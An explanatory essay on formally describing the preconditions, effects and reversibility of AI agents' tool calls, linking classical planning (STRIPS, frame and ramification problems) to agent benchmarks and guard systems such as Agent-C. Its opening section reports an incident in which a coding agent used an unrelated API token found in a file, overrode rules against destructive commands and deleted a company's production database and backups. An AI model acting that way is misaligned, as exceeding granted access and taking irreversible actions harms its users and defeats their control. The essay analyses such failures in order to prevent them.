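# Representing the Preconditions, Effects and Reversibility of AI Agents' Actions

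## What a tool call leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model, such as one that searches a calendar, runs a command or charges a card. The agent uses a tool by emitting a tool call, a request to run the function with given arguments. The call may alter the world state, meaning the facts outside the agent that its actions can change, such as files, records, payments and what people know. An action description is a structured record of that change, covering the conditions that must hold beforehand, the differences the action makes, anything it disturbs along the way, the timing, and whether anyone can undo the result. Researchers in robot planning were writing partial descriptions of this kind by 1971, but tool calls to live business systems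 normally come without them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an API token, a string that authorises requests from programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

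The whole action was one web request. Its header carried the token, and its body named a single operation, `volumeDelete`, with one argument, the volume's identifier. Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command as Crane's. Later retellings are less reliable. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent used an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud, which neither Railway nor Crane mentions.

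Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", with power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, though Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right, because a project token, as Abdelwahab describes it, limits where its holder may act, and Crane is also complaining about which operations the holder may run.

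Over the weekend the loss looked permanent. Crane restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to collect vehicles. Railway later recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Nobody could give back the time lost on Saturday, but Railway could undo the deletion when Crane could not. A claim that an action is irreversible therefore needs to specify who cannot reverse it.

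The request did not record that the volume served paying customers, that deleting it would also delete the backups, or whether Railway would keep a copy for a while. At the time, someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay. An identical request therefore has a different effect now than it did in April, and nobody could learn this by reading the request.

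Some of the missing facts were written down elsewhere. Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, included the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its confession included a guess that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". This is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour, since a language model will readily generate a plausible explanation when asked for one. Still, the guess was a false claim about the action's effects, and nothing in the request contradicted it.

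A better description might not have saved the database, because the agent was already working under written rules against destructive commands and ran one anyway. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. That seems right, but a check that blocks dangerous deletions and allows harmless ones also needs information to tell them apart, which the name `volumeDelete` does not provide.

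### What a tool definition contains

The agent bypassed the tools that Railway built for agents and sent a raw request, but a properly defined tool would generally not have carried the missing facts either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which programs offer tools to language models, and its *Tools* (2026) sets out the fields of a definition. Each tool has a name, a prose description, and an input schema, which formally defines the parameters and their types. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about its behaviour. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same core fields.

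The call contains even less. In the standard's example, a call to a weather tool consists of the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York", plus some housekeeping data about the protocol version and the client. A weather report needs nothing more, because the call is made only for its result and doesn't change anything in the world. A call that deletes a volume may return only a one-word confirmation, while the change that matters happens on a disk somewhere else. An output schema describes the confirmation but not the change to the disk.

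Where the standard does touch on conditions and consequences, it mostly leaves them to prose or to failure. One of its sample error messages reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." That is a precondition, a condition that must hold for the action to be possible or permitted, and here the agent learns of it by violating it. Another passage concerns tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket. The standard advises developers to write in the description that "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can take it into account. The advice is sensible, but a program that wanted to check the expiry date would have to parse an English sentence. The standard also recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, without requiring any field that would mark an operation as sensitive. (The annotations can do so, though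 they are optional and clients must distrust them unless the server is a trusted one.)

Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that a schema specifies how to call a tool, but not when the tool is appropriate or what state it produces. They propose giving each tool a "contract" with four parts: the state variables it requires, the state variables it produces, a risk label and an optional estimate of cost. A tool that updates a calendar might require an event identifier, produce an updated event and be labeled "high risk" because it modifies something outside the agent. Babu and Iyer trace the idea to classical planning, where the original version includes something that their contract omits.

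### The STRIPS model of action

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that planned the actions of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between locations and pushed boxes. The program represented the world as a collection of logical formulas, such as one placing the robot at location *a* and another placing box B at location *b*. It represented each action by an operator with three components. The precondition is a formula that must follow from the formulas describing the current world. The delete list contains the formulas that may stop being true when the robot acts, and the add list contains those that become true.

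The operator for pushing object *k* from place *m* to place *n* has as its precondition two statements, that the robot is at *m* and that the object is at *m*. Its delete list contains the same two statements, and its add list contains the statements that both are at *n*. Everything on neither list stays the same, so the description doesn't need to mention the other boxes, the doors or the walls.

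Fikes and Nilsson allowed arbitrary formulas and used a theorem prover to decide whether a precondition held. The version now standard in planning is simpler. A state *s* is a set of atomic facts, and an action *a* has three such sets: pre(*a*), del(*a*) and add(*a*). The action is applicable in *s* if every fact in its precondition set is present:

pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*

and if the agent then carries it out, the next state *s*′ is

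*s*′ = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The action removes the facts on its delete list from the current facts, then adds those on its add list. The order matters only when a fact is on both lists, in which case the fact remains.

In their 1971 paper, Fikes and Nilsson let the delete list contain patterns, which cover facts that can't be listed by name in advance. When the robot moves, it may end up facing a new way, so the old statement about its direction has to be removed, whatever that direction was. A pattern does this by removing every statement of the form "the robot faces *x*". The PocketOS deletion needs the same kind of entry because it took all the backups with it. Its description has to remove the volume and every statement of the form "*x* is a backup of this volume". A description that removes only the volume looks complete but is badly wrong, because it still records the backups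 as existing.

The second detail is in a footnote, where Fikes and Nilsson separate the operator from its "action routine". The planner applies operators to a model of the world while it searches for a plan, and the routine moves the robot. Nothing guarantees that the two match. If we take the agent's stated guess at face value, its operator for `volumeDelete` had one item on the delete list, a staging volume, but Railway's routine removed a production volume and cut off access to its backups. Even if the formula had been applied correctly to the operator's lists, it would have given the wrong next state.

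Babu and Iyer's contracts also lack a delete list. They represent effects as variables that a tool produces, which suits workflows where each step supplies an input for the next (find the event, get its identifier, update it). A contract for `volumeDelete` could produce a fact such as "volume deleted" and carry a high-risk label, but it would have no field for recording what no longer exists.

### An agent that books flights

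Suppose a travel agency runs an agent with five tools. `hold_seat` reserves a seat for free, and the hold lapses after 24 hours. `release_seat` gives a held seat back. `book` turns a hold into a ticket and costs 400. `cancel` ends a booking and refunds 340. `email_customer` sends the customer a message.

Let the customer's account contain 1,000, and let two seats on the flight, 14C and 14D, be free. The state is

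*s* = {free(14C), free(14D), balance(1000)}

The action `hold_seat(14C)` has these sets:

pre = {free(14C)}
del = {free(14C)}
add = {held(14C)}

The one precondition is in *s*, so the action is applicable. Removing the delete list leaves {free(14D), balance(1000)}, and adding the add list gives

*s*′ = {free(14D), balance(1000), held(14C)}

The other seat and the money do not change because they are in neither list. A second `hold_seat(14C)` is not applicable in *s*′ because free(14C) no longer holds. `release_seat(14C)` requires held(14C), deletes only that fact and adds free(14C), so applying it in *s*′ restores *s* exactly.

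The three sets are enough for everything so far except the 24-hour limit. If the agent does nothing for a day, held(14C) is replaced by free(14C), and a plan that books the seat the following afternoon will fail even though each step looked applicable when the agent made the plan. The price raises a different problem. Booking and then cancelling leaves the customer with 940, so `cancel` compensates for `book` without restoring the earlier state. We can list the fact that `email_customer` adds (the customer knows the flight number), but none of the five tools deletes that fact, and it is hard to imagine a tool that would.

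A usable description therefore keeps the precondition, delete and add sets and includes other fields as well. The description below is for `book(14C)`, called in state *s*′ while the hold is active. Some entries are facts about this invented airline that no schema would contain, so a developer would have to supply them or a program would have to learn them.

| Field | What it records | Entry for `book(14C)` |
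|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the action is meant to achieve | The customer has a ticket for seat 14C |
| Preconditions | What must hold for the action to be possible or permitted | held(14C); a balance of at least 400; the customer has approved this flight at this price |
| Effects: deleted | Facts that stop being true | held(14C), balance(1000) |
| Effects: added | Facts that become true | booked(14C), balance(600) |
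| Side effects | Effects that are not part of the purpose | The airline learns the customer's name and date of birth |
| Delayed outcomes | Effects that occur some time after the call has returned | The airline issues the ticket number some minutes later |
| Idempotence | Whether a repeat with the same arguments has no further effect | Only if the server checks for a live hold; otherwise a repeat may charge another 400 |
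| Reversibility | Whether later actions can restore the earlier state, or at least reach an acceptable one | Compensable but not reversible: `cancel` returns 340 of the 400, and the airline keeps what it has learned |
| Prior state to save | What to copy before the action overwrites it | The reference number and expiry time of the hold |

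## Preconditions: when an action is possible, permitted and sensible

The precondition entry for `book(14C)` lists a held seat, a sufficient balance and a customer's approval together, but an agent learns about them in different ways, and the consequences depend on which one fails. Preconditions come in at least four kinds, which concern the world, the agent's knowledge, its authority and the order of its calls.

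World preconditions, here the hold and the balance, are the kind the STRIPS model handles. If the hold has lapsed, the airline's server will probably reject the booking, and nothing will change.

A knowledge precondition is something the agent must know before it acts. For example, an agent needs the booking number to call `cancel`, and the number can be in the airline's database without the agent having read it. A language model may make up a number instead of looking it up as a human clerk would, and if the invented number belongs to another customer, the call cancels that customer's flight.

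The agent also needs authority, which here means that the customer has agreed to pay 400 for this flight. The server can charge the card without that agreement, in which case the call succeeds and nothing in the response shows that anything went wrong.

Finally, the agency may require the agent to check a customer's identity before handling a booking. Whether this condition holds depends on the agent's earlier calls, not on the current state of seats and money. A developer can turn it into a condition on the state by having the identity check add a fact such as `verified(customer)`, which `book` then requires. This works if a reliable program keeps the record and clears it when the agent starts serving a new customer.

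Roughly, world and knowledge preconditions determine whether an action is possible, and authority and order preconditions determine whether it is permitted. An action can be both possible and permitted but still not sensible. For example, `release_seat(14C)` is possible and permitted as soon as the agent holds the seat, but an agent that calls it just before booking gives up the seat it needs. Classical planners leave this judgement to the search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, rather than including it in the precondition.

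An input schema captures none of the four kinds of precondition, because it constrains only the arguments and these preconditions all depend on something outside them. The schema for `book` can require a seat argument made of a number and a letter, but "14C" satisfies it whether the seat is on hold, sold or on another aircraft. A developer could add a required argument called `customer_approved`, but the agent would fill it in, so a value of `true` would not show that the customer had approved.

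### The qualification problem

Suppose the developer decides to list the preconditions of `book(14C)` properly. The flight must still be on the schedule, the customer's card must not be frozen, the payment processor must be running, and the airline must not have swapped the aircraft for one without a row 14. The developer could easily add more conditions, and it is hard to see where the list should end.

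John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* describes the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more qualifications makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy imagines posing a river-crossing puzzle to a dunce, who first proposes using a bridge that the puzzle doesn't mention. When told the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

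McCarthy's answer was to write one general condition in place of the endless list. An action works unless something prevents it. For the booking, this gives

if no *z* satisfies prevents(*z*, book(14C), *s*), then booked(14C) ∈ *s*′

The developer then states the known preventers, such as a lapsed hold or a low balance. Circumscription keeps the set of preventers as small as the known facts allow, which amounts to conjecturing that nothing else prevents the action. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. For example, adding the fact that the card is frozen removes the conclusion that the booking will succeed. Anyone who writes a STRIPS precondition set makes the same conjecture implicitly, because the action counts as applicable once the listed facts hold.

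Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested assigning small probabilities to the unlikely obstacles. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they even think of sea monsters, let alone estimate their likelihood. That seems right about people, though an agency with logs of ten thousand bookings could estimate fairly well how often a booking fails for reasons nobody listed.

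A default assumption of this kind is one of several ways to handle the problem. McCarthy notes that a program may act on its conjecture at once or look for more facts first. The choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Holding a seat is free, so the agent can just try it, but a charge of 400 justifies checking the price and the hold at run time.

The agent can also make the call and deal with any error that comes back. Unlike the other replies, this covers obstacles that nobody thought of, but it works only if the failure is visible and harmless. Charging a frozen card returns an error and changes nothing, but a charge that lacks approval still succeeds. The PocketOS deletion was like the unapproved charge, because the request went through. Developers can therefore leave many world preconditions to the server, but something has to check authority and order before the call runs.

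### The gap between checking and acting

A check at run time can also be out of date by the time the action runs. The agent confirms that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*₁, where *s*₁ is the state when it checks, but the action runs in a later state *s*₂ and requires that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*₂. Another party may have changed something in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It is an old problem in operating systems, and language models make it worse because they take seconds to generate the next step, which leaves more time for the state to change.

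Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the problem in agents that operate a web browser. Their examples include an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers the spot where the agent was about to click, a price that changes while the confirmation button stays in place, and a one-time code that expires. They found the weakness across the ten open-source agents they tested. Because a web page can't be frozen while the model plans, they record changes to the page during planning and check the record immediately before the action. If something relevant has changed, the program aborts the action and tells the user. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to on the order of a tenth of a second.

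The gap also exists between ordinary tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, manually reviewed 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and found that in 56 of them a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They also had GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions alone. A monitor built on those labels caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Prose descriptions of tools evidently omit much of what a program needs to determine which calls depend on which facts.

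Neither remedy closes the gap entirely, since another customer can take a seat in 0.07 seconds. To close it, the server has to test the condition and make the change in one indivisible step. `book` could do this by taking the expected price as an argument and refusing if the price has changed. This would also ensure that a customer who agreed to pay 400 isn't charged 450.

### Enforcing order with Agent-C

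Order preconditions largely avoid this problem because the history of an agent's calls is already recorded, and someone else's purchase can't change it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each proposed call against that history.

A developer writes the rules in a small language. `Before` requires that one call precede another, and `After` requires that one follow, as when an agent that opens a file must later close it. `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order, `Forall` constrains every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. `Before` has this meaning:

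∀*t* [ call(*t*) = *P* ∧ φ₁ → ∃*t*′ < *t* ( call(*t*′) = *P*′ ∧ φ₂ ) ]

Whenever the agent calls tool *P* when condition φ₁ holds, it must have called tool *P*′ earlier, and the two calls must together satisfy condition φ₂. The conditions can refer to the arguments, the earlier call's output and the current state, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tool's developer supplies.

The rule for cancelling an order in an online shop combines several kinds of precondition. The agent must already have looked up the customer by email, or by name and zip code. The order must belong to that customer, and its status must be "pending". The agent must also have called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval, with the same order number. Another rule, about what the agent knows, lets it request a user's details only if the user ID in the call matches the ID that an earlier lookup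 returned, so a call with an invented ID fails.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C first checks that the arguments have the right types. It then reads the relevant state, appends the call to the history and translates the history and the rules into logical formulas. Z3, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, checks whether the history could continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If so, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. For example, if opened files must be closed, the agent may open a file because it can still close it later, but the run cannot end as compliant until it does. When a call is rejected, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the generated text with open-weight models, but has to restart the call with commercial ones. After too many failed attempts, it gives the model an error message.

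Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the policy, utility is the share that followed it and completed the task, and harm is the share of adversarial runs in which the agent did the forbidden thing.

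| Setting and model | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks | Harm, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 13.7 → 0 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |
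| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 | 5.9 → 0 |

Agent-C's perfect conformance scores are unsurprising, because it blocks exactly the calls that break the encoded policy. The utility column is more informative, since it shows that blocking these calls did not stop agents from finishing their work. The small open model Qwen3-32B completed about twice as many tasks within the policy. The gains for the two commercial models were modest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain on the airline tasks was hardly distinguishable from noise. The adversarial sets are also small, so 29.4% means five tasks out of 17.

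Conformance and utility depend heavily on how calls are checked. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call against the policy in English, raised Qwen3-32B's conformance on the retail tasks to 77.1% but cut its utility from 25.5% with no guard to 9.6%. AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules, reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's utility with the same model was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% against 35.8%), but its conformance was only 79.3%. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B, which took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with it and 333 without.

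Agent-C's design has two limits. First, it assumes that no other process changes the tools' state. This is reasonable in a simulated shop but not at an airline with other customers, where the state can change after any rule that reads it has been checked and before the agent acts. Second, `action_confirmed` is one of the agent's own tools, so Z3 can establish that the agent recorded an approval before cancelling the order, but not that the customer gave one.

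### Testing agents on preconditions they can read

Agent-C gives a model another try after an invalid call. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) allowed no second try, to see how often agents would attempt something impossible. It used 50 tasks, ten of them with no solution, written in PDDL, a standard planning language that descends from STRIPS. The agents received only plain English descriptions. Some tasks were classic puzzles about stacking blocks or delivering packages, and others involved assigning hospital beds or moving traffic between servers.

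The agents had nine tools. Seven only inspected the task, and returned an overview, a list of objects, a description of one object, a list of actions, a description of one action, the current state, or the history so far. `act` carried out an action, and `submit` ended the episode with a claim that the goal was reached or that the task was unsolvable. In one server task, a call that names the nonexistent traffic bucket `b4` returns an error, and the agent may continue. A call to power off a server that still carries traffic is well formed, but it violates a precondition and ends the episode. The researchers reasoned that such an action could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system.

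Agents could read all the preconditions on request, including the rule that a server must have zero load before it is powered off. Precondition violations still ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. Agents checked the current state directly before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never checked it. The best agent, GPT-4o with a simple loop of reasoning and acting, solved 40% of the solvable tasks, but the same model solved 77.5% when it had to write a complete plan in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from the agent and not from the environment, since an agent with tools could read the task, write that same plan and then carry it out. However, between 46% and 64% of the complete plans for solvable tasks still contained an invalid move, depending on the prompting method.

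One version of the agent had a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed every proposed `act` or `submit` and could send it back with a reason. Violations ended 66% of solvable episodes with the critic and 67% without it. Agents used up their allowance of calls more often with the critic (15.0% of episodes against 0.6%), because each rejected proposal used a call. The critic probably made so little difference to violations because it read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state. If the agent wrongly treated a server as idle, the critic had no further information with which to correct the mistake. Agent-C's checker does read the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator of that sort but leave open whether agents would recover after a rejection. Qwen3-32B's results with Agent-C suggest that some would.

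These failure rates may not apply to current systems, because the study deliberately used older models without long reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite). It also ran each configuration only once, and with 40 solvable tasks, only differences of more than 20 percentage points between methods could be statistically significant.

In 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks, counting both the agents and the written plans, the models recognised that no plan existed. More than a third of those successes came from one puzzle, in which a robot has no free gripper and so can never pick anything up. The models wrongly called a solvable task "unsolvable" in only one of 1,440 episodes. When agents with tools failed to recognise that a task was impossible, about nine times in ten they continued until they violated a precondition.

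## Effects: what changes, what stays the same and what happens later

In the STRIPS model, an action's effects are the facts that differ between the state before it and the state after it. This works because only the agent changes the world in a STRIPS problem. But a travel agency's agent shares the seat map with other ticket sellers. Suppose it books seat 14C in the same second that another agency sells 14D. free(14D) was true before the call and is false afterwards, so a program that compares the two states will wrongly record the loss of 14D as an effect of `book(14C)`.

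To leave out other people's changes, we have to compare two versions of the same later moment. Let *s*ₜ(*a*) be the state at time *t* if the agent performs action *a*, and let *s*ₜ(∅) be the state at time *t* if it does nothing. The effects of *a* at time *t* are

added = *s*ₜ(*a*) ∖ *s*ₜ(∅)
removed = *s*ₜ(∅) ∖ *s*ₜ(*a*)

The other agency sells 14D in both versions, so the sale drops out. The contrast also picks up effects that a before-and-after comparison misses. If the airline let the agent renew a hold in its last minute, held(14C) would be true before the call and true after it, although without the call the seat would have become free. The answer can depend on *t* as well. Releasing a hold one minute before it lapses makes a difference for one minute and then none, unless another customer takes the seat in that minute. (Researchers who penalise agents for side effects use the same kind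 of contrast, and much then depends on what they count as doing nothing.)

Nobody can observe *s*ₜ(∅) once the agent has acted. In a test environment where nothing else writes, though, comparing the states before and after the action gives nearly the right answer. Babu and Iyer infer the effects of tools this way, from simulated calls that record the state before and after each one. In a live system, the same procedure would attribute everyone else's changes to the tool. Logging each write with the identifier of the request that caused it avoids that mistake, but doesn't show what the call prevented.

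### The frame problem

Even when the agent acts alone, a description of what an action changes must also specify what stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it follows by ordinary logic that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move.

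The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which are statements that an action leaves a property unchanged. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* axioms. An agent with 100 tools and 1,000 kinds of fact would need nearly 100,000 statements such as "sending an email does not change the seat map".

Cordell Green's earlier planner worked this way. Fikes and Nilsson complained in an October 1970 technical note that each time the robot moved, Green's system might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. The add and delete lists of STRIPS made such proofs unnecessary, but an ordinary program, rather than the theorem prover, now had to compute the next state.

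Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to get the same economy within logic, by writing one rule for each kind of fact instead of one for each action. His successor state axiom for a fact *F* has the form

*F*(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ ( *F*(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*) )

The term do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*, while γ⁺ gives the conditions under which *a* makes *F* true and γ⁻ those under which *a* makes it false. In words, *F* is true afterwards if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. For a held seat *x*:

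held(*x*) after *a* ↔ *a* = hold_seat(*x*) ∨ ( held(*x*) before *a* ∧ *a* ≠ release_seat(*x*) ∧ *a* ≠ book(*x*) )

This one line also covers `email_customer`, `cancel` and any harmless tool the agency adds later. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that the number of axioms grows only with the number of facts, but *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that a single axiom becomes very long when thousands of actions affect the same fact.

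STRIPS lists and successor state axioms contain much the same information, but the lists are organized by action and the axioms by fact. Developers who document one tool at a time will naturally write the lists. The axioms are better suited to an agent whose plan depends on a hold, because a single axiom covers every action that could end the hold.

Reiter's solution rests on what *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* calls a completeness assumption, that the axioms cover every way a fact can become true or false. The developer therefore has to think of them all. The axiom for held(*x*) already violates this assumption, since a hold lapses after 24 hours without anyone calling a tool. We could fix this by treating the lapse as an action by the airline, but a live business system has many such changes that the axioms would miss, and the agent's developer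 controls few of them.

### Indirect effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical form of the frame problem as more or less solved. It also gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position in its database. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the rule for moving cups does not cover spoons. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without listing them under every action.

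Some indirect effects are easy to handle because they follow by definition. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), on a planning competition and its language PDDL2.2, gives the example of a tower of blocks with A on B and B on C, so A is above B and C, and B is above C. When the robot moves A to the table, the planner updates the basic facts, then discards all the "above" facts and derives them again, which leaves only B above C. Similarly, "the flight is full" follows from there being no free seats, so the definition of `book` need not include it.

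Cascading deletions are harder, because the dependent records are themselves stored facts. Suppose the agency adds a tool called `delete_customer`, and its database requires that any customer named in a booking exist. A customer with three bookings then asks the agency to delete the account. SQL, the standard language for databases, offers several settings for this case. `CASCADE` deletes the three bookings as well, `RESTRICT` refuses the request, and `SET NULL` keeps the bookings but blanks out the customer field. The same rule about bookings therefore produces an indirect effect under `CASCADE` and a precondition under `RESTRICT`.

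McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, found the same ambiguity in a model of a power plant. One rule there holds that if the power supply and the pump work normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank called the header. An operator turns on the pump. Three outcomes satisfy the rule with minimal further change: water enters the header, the power supply turns out to be faulty, or the pump does. Anyone who understands machinery picks the first, because they read the rule as running from cause to effect. McIlraith's procedure builds in that reading and compiles the rules into successor state axioms. With the `CASCADE` setting, the result for a booking *b* would be

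exists(*b*) after *a* ↔ *a* creates *b* ∨ ( exists(*b*) before *a* ∧ *a* ≠ delete_booking(*b*) ∧ *a* ≠ delete_customer(owner(*b*)) )

The procedure requires dependencies without loops, which partly explains the "Sometimes" in the title. Business software often doesn't meet this requirement, because companies add automations over the years and one can set off another.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such a system, a ServiceNow environment with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Companies use ServiceNow to manage equipment, support requests and staff access. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to a user. One workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items, and another removes any item that requires a higher clearance than its holder has. The agent sees only that its assignments succeeded. The paper also includes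 the log of a single update, which produced 88 audit entries across four tables, 78 of them for newly created records.

Agents attempted 50 long tasks with constraints, first with only ordinary tool replies and then also with an audit log of every database change. The table shows the results without and with the log.

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed without violating a constraint | Cost per task |
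|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% → 32% | 2% → 14% | $0.14 → $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% → 42% | 6% → 16% | $0.41 → $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% → 58% | 4% → 30% | $1.79 → $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 8% → 14% | $3.08 → $5.00 |

With 50 tasks, one task is 2%, so the smaller differences mean little. The rise for Sonnet 4.5 is large, and every model improved, but the best still failed 70% of the tasks once violations counted. An agent can see a cascade in a log only after the cascade has happened, and it still has to infer the rule behind it. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may infer more.

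### Conditional and nondeterministic effects

Many companies give their agents one tool for running SQL, which takes a single string as its argument. The tool reads the bookings if the string is `SELECT * FROM bookings` and destroys them if it is `DROP TABLE bookings`. Any label on the tool as a whole will therefore be wrong for some of its calls.

Planning languages handle this with conditional effects, which Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, trace to an earlier formalism called ADL. An action has several pairs of delete and add lists, each with a condition *c*ᵢ. The planner applies only the pairs whose conditions hold in *s*:

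*s*′ = ( *s* ∖ ⋃ delᵢ ) ∪ ⋃ addᵢ, for all *i* such that *c*ᵢ holds in *s*

If a condition of this kind is false, the action still runs, whereas a failed precondition would rule it out. The action then does something else, possibly without an error.

An action's effects may depend on the database's contents as well as the action's arguments. For example, `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE flight = 'F12'` removes no records if the flight is empty and 180 if it is full. An agent can count the matching rows first, but the number may change before the deletion. The first word of a statement is also an unreliable guide to its effects, because a `SELECT` can call a stored function that writes data. A developer who wants a read-only tool would do better to connect it through a database account without write permission and offer a second tool for changes.

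An effect is nondeterministic if the same action in the same state can lead to different results. The description then maps *s* to a set of possible next states, perhaps with probabilities. An email sent with `email_customer` might reach the inbox, bounce, or end up in a spam folder, so a plan needs a next step for each case and a way to tell which one occurred. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* extends Reiter's framework to such actions.

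Much of the apparent randomness in tool calls comes from conditions that the agent cannot see. The workflows in the ServiceNow example follow fixed rules, but if an agent doesn't know how much equipment each user already has, it can't tell why the same call is harmless for one user and causes problems for another. Distinguishing chance from hidden conditions helps an agent decide whether to retry a failed call. If a message failed because a server was briefly overloaded, sending it again may work, but if the address doesn't exist, the agent should look up the right one.

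### Read-only, idempotent and reversible actions

Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so the deletion is idempotent. It still changes the world, and it can't be undone if nobody kept a copy. Developers and researchers often confuse these properties, so it helps to define them formally. Let *f*(*s*) be the state that results from making a call in state *s*.

- The call is read-only if *f*(*s*) = *s*.
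- It is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*).
- It is reversible if some available sequence of actions *g* gives *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*.

A read-only call has all three properties. Otherwise, idempotence and reversibility are independent, as these examples show.

| Action | Read-only | Idempotent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | Yes | Yes | Yes, as there is nothing to undo |
| Set a customer's language to French | No | Yes | Yes, if someone saved the old setting |
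| Delete a file that has no copy | No | Yes | No |
| Add one loyalty point | No | No | Yes, by subtracting one |
| Email a customer | No | No | No |

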